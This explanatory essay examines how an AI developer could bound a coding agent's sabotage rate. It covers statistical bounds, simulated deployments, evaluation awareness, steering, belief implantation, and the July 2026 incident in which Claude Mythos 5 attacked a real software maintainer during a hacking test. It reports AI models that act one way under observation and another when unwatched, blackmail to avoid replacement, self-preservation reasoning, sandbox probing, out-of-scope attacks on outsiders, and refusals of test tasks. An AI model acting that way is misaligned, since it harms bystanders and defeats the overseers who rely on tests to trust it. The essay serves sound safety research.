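$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

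After 1,000 clean tasks, the company can report a rate below 0.3%. The true rate could still be higher, but then a clean test would have had less than a 5% chance. To support its tolerated rate of 1 in 100,000, the company needs 300,000 clean tasks. If it finds one violation in $n$ tasks, it can still claim a bound, but a higher one of about $4.7/n$.

This assumes that someone notices every violation. If the grader catches only a share $s$ of them, the probability that a task produces a violation that anyone sees is $ps$, and the bound becomes

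$$p \approx \frac{3}{ns}$$

If the grader catches half of all violations, the company needs 600,000 clean tasks instead of 300,000. It can estimate $s$ by planting violations in M's work but, as with planted objectives, real ones may be harder to find. If the grader never recognises some kind of sabotage, $s$ is zero for that kind, and no number of clean tasks can bound its rate.

The formula also requires the tasks to be independent. If most of the 300,000 come from a few projects and involve similar fixes, they contain much less information than 300,000 independent tasks would.

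The stricter standard of about one violation in a billion tasks would take 3 billion clean tasks to demonstrate. Employees submit 2 million tasks a year, so collecting that many would take 1,500 years.

### OpenAI's simulated deployments

*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) describes how OpenAI estimates such rates for a new model. The researchers take real ChatGPT conversations with an earlier model, remove identifying information and cut each one off after a user message. The new model then writes the next reply. Automated graders look for 20 known kinds of misbehaviour, and a separate audit looks for new kinds. After release, the researchers apply the same graders to the new model's real conversations and compare the results with the forecasts. The study used about 1.3 million conversations from four GPT-5-series models,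 dating from August 2025 to March 2026.

The researchers preregistered the claim that GPT-5.4 would show no new kind of misaligned behaviour at a rate of about 0.003% or more. They then audited about 700,000 real conversations from after the release and found no new kind.

The $3/n$ rule would have given about 0.0004%. The researchers used a higher figure because they relied on the audit to find a behaviour only if it appeared at least ten times. They also allowed for up to ten new behaviours. To keep the total risk of missing one below 5%, each could have at most a 0.5% chance of appearing fewer than ten times. That requires an average of about 20 appearances, and 20 in 700,000 is roughly 0.003%.

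This calculation assumes that the audit finds every new behaviour that appears at least ten times, but there is little evidence for this. Williams and colleagues report that the audit would have caught "calculator hacking", a new behaviour in GPT-5.1, before release. In calculator hacking, the model uses its browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched the web. They call this limited evidence because it involves a single, relatively common behaviour. If the audit recognised only half of all occurrences and still needed ten recognised occurrences to find a behaviour, the threshold would double to about 0.006%.

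For known misbehaviour, the simulation predicted the direction of change correctly 84% of the time when a rate rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5. But the GPT-5.4 forecasts were no more accurate than assuming that every rate would stay the same as the previous model's, partly because many rates barely changed. Williams and colleagues produced the final version of the GPT-5.4 forecasts after the model's release, but before looking at the results.

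The worst forecast was for calculator hacking. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the real figure was 35.2, about 21 times as high. Williams and colleagues attribute this mostly to differences between the simulated environment and the real one. They estimate that with a perfect simulated environment, their largest error would have been about 2.5-fold.

A larger sample doesn't correct this kind of error. If a simulation might understate M's violation rate by a factor of 21, the company would need to show a simulated rate below 1 in 2.1 million to support a real rate of 1 in 100,000. That would take about 6.3 million clean tasks instead of 300,000.

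Simulated deployments do have a clear advantage over ordinary tests because models find them harder to recognise as tests. When asked to classify transcripts, GPT-5.2 identified 98.9% to 100% of those from traditional evaluations as tests, but only 5.4% of real conversations. Thoughts about how people oversee it appeared in its reasoning in 62% to 76% of alignment tests and 0.12% of real conversations. It explicitly mentioned being in an evaluation in 1.2% to 26.8% of alignment tests and 0.018% of real conversations. On all three measures, the rates for simulated conversations were within a factor of 2.6 of those for real ones.

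M is harder to simulate than a chatbot because what it does next depends on files, servers and test results. Letting an untested model act on live systems could cause the harm the company wants to predict, so Williams and colleagues had another language model imitate the tools. They gave it the original transcript, the code as it stood at the time, examples of past tool responses and read-only access to network services. They tried this on about 120,000 sessions of OpenAI employees using the company's coding agent. A judge that saw a real and a simulated continuation side by side mistook the simulated one for the real one 49.5% of the time, close to chance. When the simulator lacked the extra information, the judge made this mistake only 11.6% of the time.

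This is encouraging for the company, but 120,000 sessions is a small sample for its purpose. Even if every session were clean and the grader were perfect, the sample would support only the claim that the failure rate is below 1 in 40,000.

Outsiders cannot rerun most of this work because the conversations are private. Williams and colleagues repeated the chatbot forecasts with WildChat, a public collection of older conversations, and the average error grew from a factor of 1.75 to a factor of 2.44. An outside auditor could still do a rough check with the public data.

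### Failures too rare to sample

Williams and colleagues give an example of a failure that their method would probably miss, a catastrophe that happens once in 10 million conversations. A simulation of 1 million conversations has only about a 10% chance of including one. For a 95% chance, they would need to simulate 30 million, and the grader would still have to recognise the catastrophe. A service that handled 100 million conversations a month would have about ten such failures each month. Großmann makes a similar point when arguing that near-perfect alignment may not be good enough for widely used systems.

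The company could sample risky tasks more often and correct for this afterwards. Suppose M could commit a violation only in the 1% of tasks where someone has denied it a permission it needs. After 300,000 such tasks without a violation, the company could put the rate among them below 1 in 100,000, and the rate among all tasks below 1 in 10 million. A random sample would have to be 100 times larger to give the same bound. But the smaller sample is enough only if the other 99% of tasks are safe, which these tests do not check.

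Another approach is to extrapolate from a small sample of prompts to a larger one. Williams and colleagues cite several attempts to estimate rare behaviours, including *Forecasting rare language model behaviors*, a 2025 paper by Jones, Tong and colleagues. A model has some probability of misbehaving on each prompt, and researchers can sometimes estimate that probability even when it is too small for the behaviour to show up in a few attempts. They can then measure how the highest probability in a sample grows with the size of the sample. In an invented example, the riskiest of 1,000 prompts leads to misbehaviour once in a billion attempts, the riskiest of 10,000 once in 100 million, and the riskiest of 100,000 once in 10 million. If this pattern continued, the riskiest of 10 million prompts would lead to misbehaviour once in 100,000 attempts.

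This can reveal a danger before anyone has observed it, but only if the pattern continues. That seems most plausible for failures that become gradually more likely as prompts become more unusual or provocative. A backdoor that requires a valid digital signature would not fit such a pattern, because ordinary prompts don't come partway to triggering it.

The same difficulty arose long ago in ordinary software. Littlewood and Strigini discuss a common requirement for passenger aircraft, fewer than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours of operation. Even at one failure per billion hours, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure over 30 years. They calculate that someone with no prior opinion who sees a program run without failure for some length of time should give it an even chance of running that long again without failure. For an even chance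 of a billion hours without failure, that person would first have to see it run for a billion hours without failure, which is about 114,000 years. Running many copies at once would shorten the wait, but the copies would still have to run for a billion hours in total.

Starting with a strong belief that the software is reliable does little to help. In one example, the software must have an even chance of surviving a million hours, but testers have only a thousand hours. They would have to believe that it met the requirement almost before they began testing. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, IEC 61508, an international standard for safety-related systems, also recognises that such high reliability is very hard to demonstrate by statistical testing.

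Littlewood and Strigini also cite data from some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of operation. Fixing a fault may introduce a new one, and the only way they see to gain confidence that it hasn't is to run the software for a long time again. Likewise, if the company finds a violation after 250,000 clean tasks and retrains M to remove it, those tasks are evidence about the old version.

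### A model that picks its moment

The $3/n$ bound relies on each task being another chance for M to fail. That is reasonable for honest mistakes, which can happen in any task, but much less so if M decides when to misbehave.

Suppose M commits sabotage whenever it has a real chance to do serious harm unnoticed, and that such a chance comes up in 1 task out of 10 million. A test on 300,000 ordinary tasks has only about a 3% chance of including one. The company would almost certainly find no violations and report a violation rate below 1 in 100,000. The report would be correct, but M would still commit sabotage the first time it could. With a million tasks in six months, there is about a 10% chance that M would get such an opportunity.

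A much larger sample would include some of these tasks, but when the company replays one in a simulation, the opportunity is no longer real. If M can detect this, it will behave well there too. Oversampling risky tasks has the same weakness, and the company must also guess which tasks M would treat as opportunities.

The conversations in a simulated deployment come from an earlier model, which may have had fewer permissions or less ability to exploit them. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that old conversations may not expose risks that come from a new model's capabilities. They also say that detecting deceptive behaviour often depends on the model's written reasoning revealing its intent, and that future models may learn to hide it.

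A measured rate is still useful. The company can use it to estimate how often M makes dangerous mistakes in ordinary work or follows malicious instructions on a web page. But, like any set of clean transcripts, it provides almost no evidence about whether M is waiting for an opportunity to misbehave.

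## Judging what a model would do with a real opportunity

The company still has to support its counterfactual claim that M would commit no violations even if it had a real chance to do serious harm unnoticed. It can't safely give M such a chance, and what M does with a fake one may differ from what it would do with a real one.

The company could ease this dilemma by offering M a real opportunity to do something minor, such as switching off a log that has a hidden backup. But if M is waiting to do serious harm, it has a good reason to pass up minor opportunities. Serious opportunities occasionally arise by accident, as one did at the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) in July 2026, but nobody can plan a test around them.

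A better approach relies on the fact that M can only act on what it observes. If M cannot distinguish a fake opportunity from a real one, it should treat them alike. So the company needs a fake opportunity that M mistakes for a real one, and some way to know that M did. The main obstacle is evaluation awareness, which means that a model recognises that somebody is testing it, or acts on signs of a test.

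### Tests that change what they measure

Philosophers have studied a similar problem with dispositions, such as the fragility of a glass. On the simplest account, a glass is fragile if it would break when struck. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dispositions* (2006) describes several counterexamples. C. B. Martin (1994) imagined a live wire attached to a device, called a fink, that makes the wire dead whenever a conductor touches it, so anyone who tests the live wire by touching it will find it dead. A mask leaves the disposition in place but stops it from showing, as packing material does for a fragile glass. A mimicker produces the behaviour without the disposition. In David Lewis's example, a sturdy styrofoam dish makes a distinctive sound when struck, and someone who hates styrofoam hears it and tears the dish apart.

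All three can happen in a test of M. If M recognises the test and holds back, its recognition is a mask. If the wording of the test makes M adopt a more cautious character that really has no wish to sabotage anything, the wording is a fink. If M takes the whole scenario for fiction and plays the villain, the test is a mimicker. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026) makes a related distinction for real tests, warning that evaluators can overestimate misaligned actions when a model is aware that it is in a simulation, and underestimate them when it is aware that it is in an alignment evaluation.

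Philosophers disagree about whether a glass in packing material is still disposed to break when struck. Some say it is disposed to break when struck *without the packing*. The company can similarly claim that M would not sabotage its work when it believes that the opportunity is real. This makes the claim clearer, but somebody still has to make M believe this or find another way to learn what it would do if it did. Lewis's repair for finks refers to an internal property. For example, a live wire has free electrons, and it would conduct electricity if it kept them for long enough after being touched. For M, the counterpart would be evidence from its activations.

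### Engineers do this with bridges

Someone might object that untested counterfactuals are ordinary. Engineers say what load would make a bridge collapse without loading it until it does, and nobody calls their claims unverifiable.

The objection is right that a claim can be well supported even if nobody has tested it directly. But the engineers have a theory that connects the conditions they tested with the ones they didn't. They have pulled samples of the same steel to the breaking point. They can calculate how a load spreads through a structure, and they have checked such calculations against many other structures, including some that failed. The steel is also no stronger in a laboratory than in use.

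Alignment has a few pieces of such a theory. Models with planted behaviours are a little like the steel samples, and OpenAI's simulated deployments gave fairly good forecasts for some common kinds of misbehaviour. But no accepted theory lets the company use M's behaviour when the stakes are low or somebody is watching to calculate what it will do when the stakes are high and nobody is watching. Engineers can give a bridge a safety margin by designing it for twice the expected load, because they know roughly how stress grows with load. A safety margin doesn't help much with M, which might behave perfectly until it is confident that nobody will catch it.

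### When two hypotheses predict the same test results

Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment*, proves a limit on what tests of behaviour can establish. The proof uses these definitions:

- An evaluation $E$ is a finite procedure that can produce only certain transcripts, $\mathcal{H}_E$.
- A hypothesis $\theta$ specifies how the model behaves in every situation, including those that no test covers. One hypothesis might be that M never sabotages anything, and another that it does so when it sees no sign of a test.
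- A signal $z$ is anything the model observes that correlates with being in a test, such as a phrase in its instructions.
- The policy $\pi_\theta(a \mid h, z)$ is the probability that the model takes action $a$ after the transcript so far, $h$, given the signal.

A model counts as evaluation-aware if its policy depends on such a signal. It doesn't have to understand what the signal means.

The theorem makes three assumptions. The evaluator sees only transcripts in $\mathcal{H}_E$, the possible hypotheses include some whose policies depend on $z$, and two of the hypotheses agree on everything the test can produce but differ elsewhere. The test then cannot tell those two apart. To see why, let $w(z)$ be the probability that the test gives the model signal $z$. Let $q_i$ be the probability of the evaluator's $i$-th message, given the transcript so far, and $p_i(z)$ the probability of the model's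 $i$-th action under its policy. A transcript with $t$ exchanges then has probability

$$\sum_z w(z)\; q_1\,p_1(z)\; q_2\,p_2(z) \cdots q_t\,p_t(z)$$

Only the model's own probabilities, $p_i(z)$, could differ between the two hypotheses, and by assumption they don't. Every transcript is therefore equally probable under both, so the likelihood ratio is exactly 1 no matter how many times the test is run.

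The argument depends almost entirely on the third assumption, which would hold even for a model with no evaluation awareness, since two models that differ on a single untested prompt also satisfy it. The signal matters because a random sample of M's tasks supports a bound on its violation rate only if M treats the sampled tasks like the rest of its work, and a model that can detect the sampling might not.

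Santos-Grueiro also derives a bound on how much this can matter. Let $V$ be the largest difference, between tests and deployment, in the probability of any set of actions. Let $I$ be the mutual information between the model's observations and whether it is in a test, a measure of how much the first reveals about the second. Then

$$V \le \sqrt{2I}$$

If the observations don't reveal whether the model is in a test or in deployment, it must behave the same way in both. A related bound is easier to use. When half of the observations come from tests and half from deployment, $V$ is at most twice the best possible guesser's advantage over chance in telling them apart. If that guesser is right 51% of the time, $V$ is at most 2 percentage points.

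Realistic tests alone could guarantee that M's violation rate in deployment is no more than 1 in 100,000 above its rate in the company's tests only if the best guesser beat chance at telling tests from deployment by no more than 0.0005 percentage points. Measuring accuracy that finely would take about 10 billion guesses. The bound is a worst case, because a model that can detect a test might not behave differently in it.

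In a toy example, Santos-Grueiro simulated agents crossing a grid with lava. During testing, the safe bridge always had visible guardrails. One agent always tried to avoid the lava, while another took risky shortcuts when it saw too few guardrails. Over 100,000 test runs each, the first agent failed 0.009% of the time and the second 0.008%. In deployment, where only half of the layouts had guardrails, the first failed in 0.024% of runs and the second in 48.4%.

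As a demonstration, the paper also describes how Santos-Grueiro trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small language model, on about 1,500 examples. The training taught it to answer with the label "refuse" when its instructions stated that it was in an evaluation and "comply" when they stated that it was in deployment. On new requests with the same two sets of instructions, it chose the intended label every time.

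With paraphrased instructions, the model did so in only 15.9% of 2,880 cases. Two thirds of its answers contained neither label. When it did give a label, it chose "comply" only once and otherwise refused. It seems to have learned to react to particular wording, with little general concept of an evaluation.

The demonstration proves that a language model can contain such a switch. Santos-Grueiro also uses it to argue against the expectation that training favours simpler, unconditional behaviour, since ordinary fine-tuning produced the switch easily. That argument is weak because the training examples explicitly taught the model to switch, so the result doesn't show whether a model would learn to switch without them.

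Two kinds of evidence could avoid the theorem's limit. One is a test that gives no sign of being a test and covers the situations in which the hypotheses differ. The other is evidence from inside the model, because two models can compute the same answers differently. Santos-Grueiro recommends adding internal evidence but does not claim that current interpretability tools are good enough for guarantees. The theorem also does not address how probable each hypothesis was before the test. If training almost never produces models that behave well only under observation, the company has less reason to worry.

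### Training that rewards good behaviour only under observation

In *Training Natural Schemers*, Mitrani Hadida, Jaworski and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model could learn to behave differently when watched without any training examples of that behaviour. They trained Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model, to have four traits that they think ordinary training could produce. The model aimed to help as many people as possible over time, treated rules as means to an end, judged risks by their probability and had knowledge of how oversight works.

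They then used reinforcement learning in three settings, each with a company rule that made the model less helpful. In the sales setting, for example, the rule was to push the paid plan even though the free one suited the user. The model found out from a file whether anyone was monitoring the session. In training, someone always was, and the model earned rewards for doing the task well and following the rule. So a model that always followed the rule would earn the same reward as one that followed it only when monitored.

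The researchers measured how much more often the model followed the rule when the file showed that someone was monitoring it. The figures after training are averages over four runs.

| Setting | Company rule | Gap before reinforcement learning | Gap after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | Recommend the paid plan whatever the user needs | 10 points | 95 points |
| Sensitive questions | Withhold the answer or send the question to a weaker model | 18 points | 43 points |
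| Code checking | Skip the type errors in free users' code | 1 point | 61 points |

A classifier that read the model's reasoning attributed at least 92% of the model's rule-following under monitoring to concern about oversight. One trace from before reinforcement learning included the concern that a reviewer might take the model out of service, leaving it unable to help future users. After the same reinforcement learning, a control model without the planted traits showed no gap in two settings and some gap in the third, which Mitrani Hadida and colleagues attribute to ordinary rule-following.

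As evidence that training can create the problem, this is better than the Llama demonstration, but it doesn't show how often that happens. Mitrani Hadida and colleagues chose the traits to lead to conditional behaviour, and chose the wording of the requests partly because it produced the reasoning they wanted to study. The control also had much less fine-tuning. The result replicated fully on one other model and partly on another, but not on the Nemotron models. The misbehaviour was benign, since the model broke the rules to help users.

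The study suggests that the company can check whether every task that earned M a reward looked monitored. If so, training rewarded always behaving well no more than behaving well only when watched. Some of the rewarded tasks should have looked unmonitored, although this again depends on M believing that they were.

The study also tested how far the behaviour spread. A model trained in any one of the three settings also behaved conditionally in the other two. But in a separate test, where the model had to summarise a recommendation to replace it, reinforcement learning did not increase misrepresentation. The rate was 13% before and between 4.5% and 11% after. Someone who knew how the model behaved in sales might have correctly predicted its behaviour in code checking but been wrong about how it would respond to a threat to itself.

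### Does recognising a test change behaviour?

Models might often recognise a test without changing their behaviour. *Agentic Misalignment* (Lynch et al., Anthropic, 2025) includes a scenario in which a model can blackmail an executive to stop the company from replacing it. An evaluator could sort runs of such a scenario by whether the model wrote that the situation was real or a test, then compare the blackmail rates.

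A higher rate in the "real" runs would suggest, but not show, that the belief caused the blackmail. A model that happens to reason cautiously in one run might be more likely both to suspect a test and to behave well. It might also choose an action first and then describe the situation to fit. To separate these explanations, researchers have to change what the model believes, not only record what it writes.

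*HarvestBench* (2026) uses a game to measure whether models will pay to avoid running over animals. When the researchers told a Claude Sonnet model that it was in an evaluation, the share of animals it killed fell from 19% to 10%. The same statement had no significant effect on a Claude Haiku model. But when they told the models that animal deaths would count towards the score, both killed fewer than 1%. Knowing what the test measured apparently mattered more than knowing that it was a test. This complicates sabotage tests, because an obvious opportunity for sabotage may reveal what the evaluators are looking for.

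Other evidence is mixed. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues, 2026) cites one study in which adding or removing thoughts about evaluation changed how often models took covert actions, and another in which similar changes had at most small effects on the answers of open-weight models. So the company can't assume a standard correction for evaluation awareness and has to measure the effect on M.

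### More realistic scenarios

In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) looked for sabotage in a situation much like M's. They tested Claude Opus 4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5 and a pre-release version of Claude Opus 4.5 as research assistants inside an AI company. The assistants had to help change or monitor an AI model, which in some scenarios was the assistant itself. An assistant might, for instance, have to write training data to reduce a model's self-preservation. Each task gave the assistant ways to do the work badly on purpose.

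The tests used Petri, with Sonnet 4.5 simulating the user and the results of tool calls. Without guidance, the simulator sometimes produced suspiciously convenient tools or obviously fake results, so Souly and colleagues copied the tools and message patterns of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. When Sonnet 4.5 compared transcripts from the two versions, it rated the new version's transcript as less like a test 74% of the time.

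None of the test runs contained confirmed sabotage. An automated grader flagged a few runs, but people reviewed some of these and judged every one they reviewed to be a false alarm. Sonnet 4.5 and the early Opus 4.5 often refused to help, objecting, for example, that models should be free to report wrongdoing. An open refusal isn't sabotage, but it makes the test less informative because we can't tell whether the model would have sabotaged the work.

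Souly and colleagues point out that a model might suspect a test because the environment looks fake or because the task is unusual. To separate the two, they took ordinary coding tasks from their own use of Claude Code and reran them in the simulation. Most models then did no better than chance at picking out the simulated version from a pair of transcripts, and the best was right 62% of the time. Even if 62% is the best any guesser could do, the earlier bound still allows behaviour to differ by up to 24 percentage points. But the improved environment was clearly a much weaker clue than the task. On the sabotage scenarios, models could still tell which transcript came from a test, often because the situation was so sensitive.

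Suspicion caused by the task is less of a problem if M's real work includes the same kinds of task, because M would then be suspicious in deployment too and the test would still be representative. M does research for an AI company, so the company could build its test scenarios from M's most sensitive real assignments. If M behaves well whenever it suspects a test, its suspicion would also protect the company during those assignments.

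This protection lasts only while M is unsure whether an opportunity is real. Souly and colleagues acknowledge that a model might sabotage research only when it was highly confident that nobody would catch it, and that their tests might miss this. Realistic scenarios therefore support a claim about the kinds of opportunity that the company can imitate well. They leave unchecked any opportunity that comes with convincing proof that it is real, unless the company can fake that proof.

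The study also provides no detection rate for sabotage. Souly and colleagues say their grader was hard to tune because they had no confirmed cases. The company could address this by running models with planted conditional behaviour through the same scenarios. Mitrani Hadida and colleagues plan to release their own such models for this kind of testing, but those models secretly help users too much and may be a poor substitute for one that secretly harms its developer.

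### Awareness that a model doesn't mention

The simplest way to check whether a model believed a test was real is to read its reasoning. Across the UK AISI scenarios, the early version of Opus 4.5 mentioned that it might be in a test in 12.7% of cases without extended reasoning and 17.1% with it. The figures for Sonnet 4.5 were 26.5% and 36.3%. GPT-5 never mentioned this, but the researchers couldn't see its reasoning.

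Such figures are lower bounds, because a model can recognise a test without writing about it. Donnelly and colleagues cite another UK AISI comparison in which Claude Opus 4.6 mentioned tests less often than Opus 4.5 (2.3% against 11.0%) but identified them far more often when asked afterwards (45.5% against 12.5%). Mentions could fall because the tests have become more convincing or because the models have stopped writing down their suspicions.

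The alternative is to look for evaluation awareness in a model's activations. To test this, Donnelly and colleagues needed a model whose unspoken awareness they could observe. They trained Qwen3.5-27B on about 164,000 synthetic documents about a fictional family of models that add a section sign (§) to their answers when they think they are in an evaluation. Further training taught the model to leave any mention of being evaluated out of its reasoning while keeping the sign in its answer.

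The sign appeared in 99.7% of answers to exam questions, but in only 5.0% of answers to harmful requests from a safety benchmark. When the researchers told the model that it was in an evaluation, the second figure rose to 94.3%. When they told it that it wasn't, the sign almost disappeared everywhere. The sign therefore depends on what the model has been told about its situation, but when the model has been told nothing, it depends mainly on whether the question looks like an exam question. In tasks that involved tools, the model rarely produced the sign even when told it was in an evaluation. M's work involves tools, so the results may not carry over to M.

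Donnelly and colleagues then tried to predict the sign from activations recorded before it appeared, using methods developed on the original model. They scored each method by the median of its best version over four benchmarks, where guessing scores 0.5. Linear probes scored 0.66. The Jacobian lens, which translates activations into the words they make more likely, scored 0.72. An activation oracle, a copy of the model trained to answer questions about activations, scored 0.63. On one benchmark, no method clearly beat guessing. These scores are probably a little too high, because the researchers compared many versions of each method on the same benchmarks.

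One model with an artificial sign isn't enough to show whether these methods would work on M. But that setup was meant to be an easy case, and the results are a good reason not to treat a clean probe reading as proof that M believed a test was real.

### Changing what the model believes

If the company can't make a scenario convincing enough, it could, for example, steer M's activations towards those typical of deployment, which is similar to an idea in Anthropic's interpretability sketch. Donnelly and colleagues tried this on their model and compared it with telling the model about its situation. The table gives the share of answers that contained the sign.

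| Type of prompt | No intervention | Steered towards deployment | Told "deployment" | Told "not an evaluation" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exam questions (MMLU) | 99.7% | 90.6% | 98.3% | 0.1% |
| Common misconceptions (TruthfulQA) | 99.9% | 79.1% | 97.9% | 0.5% |
| Reasoning problems (BBH) | 63.2% | 37.9% | 61.0% | 0.9% |
| Real users' conversations (WildChat) | 14.8% | 0.9% | 7.6% | 0.2% |
| Harmful requests (HarmBench) | 5.0% | 0.2% | 3.3% | 0.0% |

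Steering nearly eliminated the sign where it was already rare, but mostly failed where the model produced it almost every time. The company would most need steering for tests that M finds obvious, which is where this version helped least. Telling the model that it was not in an evaluation worked much better, but a more capable model might have good reason not to believe that. Even when the sign disappears, the belief may remain, because steering might have weakened only the habit of writing the sign.

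Steering can still improve a test. If M never sabotages anything in the ordinary version of a scenario but often does when steered towards deployment, that would be a serious warning, although the company would have to check that other changes of the same size don't have the same effect. If M behaves well in both versions, that is better evidence than the ordinary test alone, provided the steering changed what M believed. There is currently only weak evidence that steering does this.

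The second option is to train false beliefs into a copy of M. Researchers can already do this with synthetic documents, as in the 2025 auditing game, but they have to repeat the training for every claim. Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, tried to train a single model that would believe whatever appeared between special tags in its instructions. They fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on documents about thousands of invented facts, putting the relevant fact in the tags before each document. They tested the model on new facts, counting an answer as a success only if the model relied on the fact and didn't mention where it came from.

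The original model succeeded on simple questions 9% of the time, compared with 65% after training on 100 facts and 86% after training on 10,000. The belief was weaker when users challenged it, especially if the fact was absurd. Sutradhar and Roger used the Jacobian lens to look for words such as "false" and "wrong" in the model's activations, and found few signs that it internally treated the facts as false. This is encouraging, but the same kind of tool did poorly in the other study at detecting when a model recognized an evaluation without saying so.

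The company would want to implant the fact that M is in deployment. Sutradhar and Roger tried implanting facts about the model's situation in some of Lynch and colleagues' scenarios. The tags did not clearly work better than putting the same text in ordinary instructions or editing the scenario, perhaps partly because small models often acted as though they believed the ordinary instructions. The researchers do not claim that their model believed facts about its own situation, because they could not tell from its behaviour whether it believed them or was going along with what they had told it.

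They also tried reinforcement learning to stop the model from mentioning the tags. This raised the success rate on some tests, but it may only have taught the model not to mention its source. An auditor who trained M this way could end up with a model that acts as if a test were real and no longer writes anything that reveals its doubts.

Even if the method worked perfectly, the copy would no longer be M 1.0. Fine-tuning could change how it responds to an opportunity as well as what it believes about one. The company would need evidence that the copy and M make the same choices when they hold the same beliefs. It could check this with harmless decisions. To check it for the decision that matters, the company would have to make M believe in a serious opportunity without changing M, which was the original problem.

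## A case where the opportunity was real: the July 2026 incident at the UK AI Security Institute

In July 2026, during a test of hacking ability at UK AISI, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 attacked a real person who had nothing to do with the test. Nobody had planned to give the model a real opportunity to do harm. Anthropic had published a long assessment of the model's alignment less than seven weeks earlier, and both organisations later replayed the episode. Readers can therefore compare Anthropic's claims with what the model did, and see how much the replays explain.

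### What Anthropic claimed in June

Anthropic released Mythos 5 to a small number of vetted partners. Fable 5, the version for general use, has the same weights with additional safeguards. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) put the overall alignment risk at "very low" and described Mythos 5's behaviour as roughly comparable to that of Opus 4.8, an earlier Claude model. Anthropic looked for harmful actions that Mythos 5 took entirely on its own initiative and found few examples that were even debatably concerning.

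The main evidence came from about 2,900 sessions in which another model probed Mythos 5 in simulated scenarios. Anthropic also had models review several hundred thousand transcripts from training, and saw no sign of "unexpected coherent goals". In monitoring internal use, it found Mythos 5 getting round restrictions in fewer than 0.01% of responses. Researchers also steered Mythos 5 to reduce its awareness of being tested. Its behaviour didn't change dramatically, so they concluded that this awareness was probably not hiding egregious misbehaviour in the kinds of setting they had tested.

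The card also contained warnings. Mythos 5 occasionally took reckless or destructive actions while pursuing a user's goal, somewhat more often than Opus 4.8 did. It had probed the limits of its sandbox (a sealed-off test environment), and in rare cases had convinced itself that instructions allowed more than they did. In hindsight, these behaviors look like milder versions of what happened in July.

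### The incident, and which claims it refutes

UK AISI ran the test under deliberately permissive conditions, with some safety filters switched off and internet access allowed, according to its *Incident Report*. Mythos 5 had to retrieve hidden information from a simulated computer network. When its first attempts failed, it turned to a software project on the public internet, whose maintainer was a real person unrelated to the exercise. It submitted malicious code to the project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. The attempt failed, and UK AISI knows of no resulting harm.

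UK AISI counted 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs, as quoted in Schneier (2026), *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges*. Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two.

A single event like this settles some claims about Mythos 5 and leaves others open:

| Claim | Status after the incident |
|---|---|
| It never acts against people outside its task | False |
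| It does so only rarely | Open, and the answer depends on which tasks count |
| It has no hidden objective of its own | Open, because the attack served the task it had been given |
| Its alignment risk is very low | Less likely, though one event can't refute a probability |
| It would not attack someone it recognised as real | Open, because it described its targets as simulated |
| The safeguards on generally released models would stop such an attack | Open, because they were switched off |

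Anthropic never made the first claim, and its admission of occasional recklessness is compatible with the incident. But in the September system card for the next versions of these models, Anthropic raised its rating of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from very low to low, because recent incidents in cyber tests had made the company less certain.

The fifth claim, the counterfactual one, is about what Mythos 5 would do with an opportunity it believed was real. During the attack, it called the people it was targeting "personas". If it really believed the maintainer was part of the exercise, the incident doesn't show what it would do in that case. In its technical report, which Willison quotes, UK AISI called it "uncertain to what extent the model recognised" that its targets were real people.

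### Replaying the episode

UK AISI published its investigation, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, on 23 October 2026. The investigation used the summaries that agents rely on during long tasks. When the record of earlier work becomes too long for the model to read at once, the software replaces it with a summary, and the model continues from there. The researchers took the summary from the moment when Mythos 5 was about to submit the malicious code, edited it, and then either let the model resume the task or asked it direct questions about the maintainer. Resumed runs lasted up to 50 turns and had no internet connection, so another model made up the tool results.

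The original summary wrongly described real people as simulated, so the researchers corrected this in every version. They then added up to 16 edits suggesting that the maintainer was a real person outside the exercise. In separate edits, they wrote that the accounts fell outside the authorised targets, that Mythos 5 had found them only through a coincidental keyword match, and that nothing in the test network used the project's software, so the attack wouldn't reach the hidden information.

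After about four edits, Mythos 5 usually answered that an attack would be out of scope and would harm a real person, but it attacked anyway when it resumed the task. With all 16 edits, it still attacked or prepared to attack in all 25 runs. By the reasoning behind the $3/n$ rule, this supports a rate of at least about 89% for this behavior in this setup.

The researchers then added a section that explicitly told the model not to attack these people. Mythos 5 stopped in 22 of 25 runs and attacked in the other 3. With so few runs, the true attack rate could be from about 3% to 31%. The researchers note that such an instruction would often come from the user or the system prompt, where Mythos 5 might obey it more reliably.

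These replays all start with the attack already under way, and the summary lists further steps towards it. In June, Anthropic had reported that Mythos 5 was somewhat more vulnerable than other recent Claude models to text that someone else had written as if it were the model's own, and that it continued more readily when that text showed it misbehaving. So Mythos 5 may have persisted in the replays partly because the text already showed it carrying out the attack. A separate replay by Anthropic measured how often the model started the attack. Kumari's *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* reports that, from one point in the transcript, Mythos 5 did so in 83% of runs, compared with 0% to 13% for three other models.

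### Did Mythos 5 know?

The question itself may have prompted Mythos 5 to judge that the maintainer was real, which it would not have done while working. The gap between its answers and its conduct therefore doesn't establish that it knew this when it attacked. Models explicitly considered possible harm in only 11% to 57% of the runs where they attacked, depending on the model.

The gap also depended on how the question was worded. When UK AISI asked whether an attack would harm a real person, six of the seven models in its main comparison often attacked in situations where they had said it would. When it asked whether the maintainer was real, only Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 showed a clear gap.

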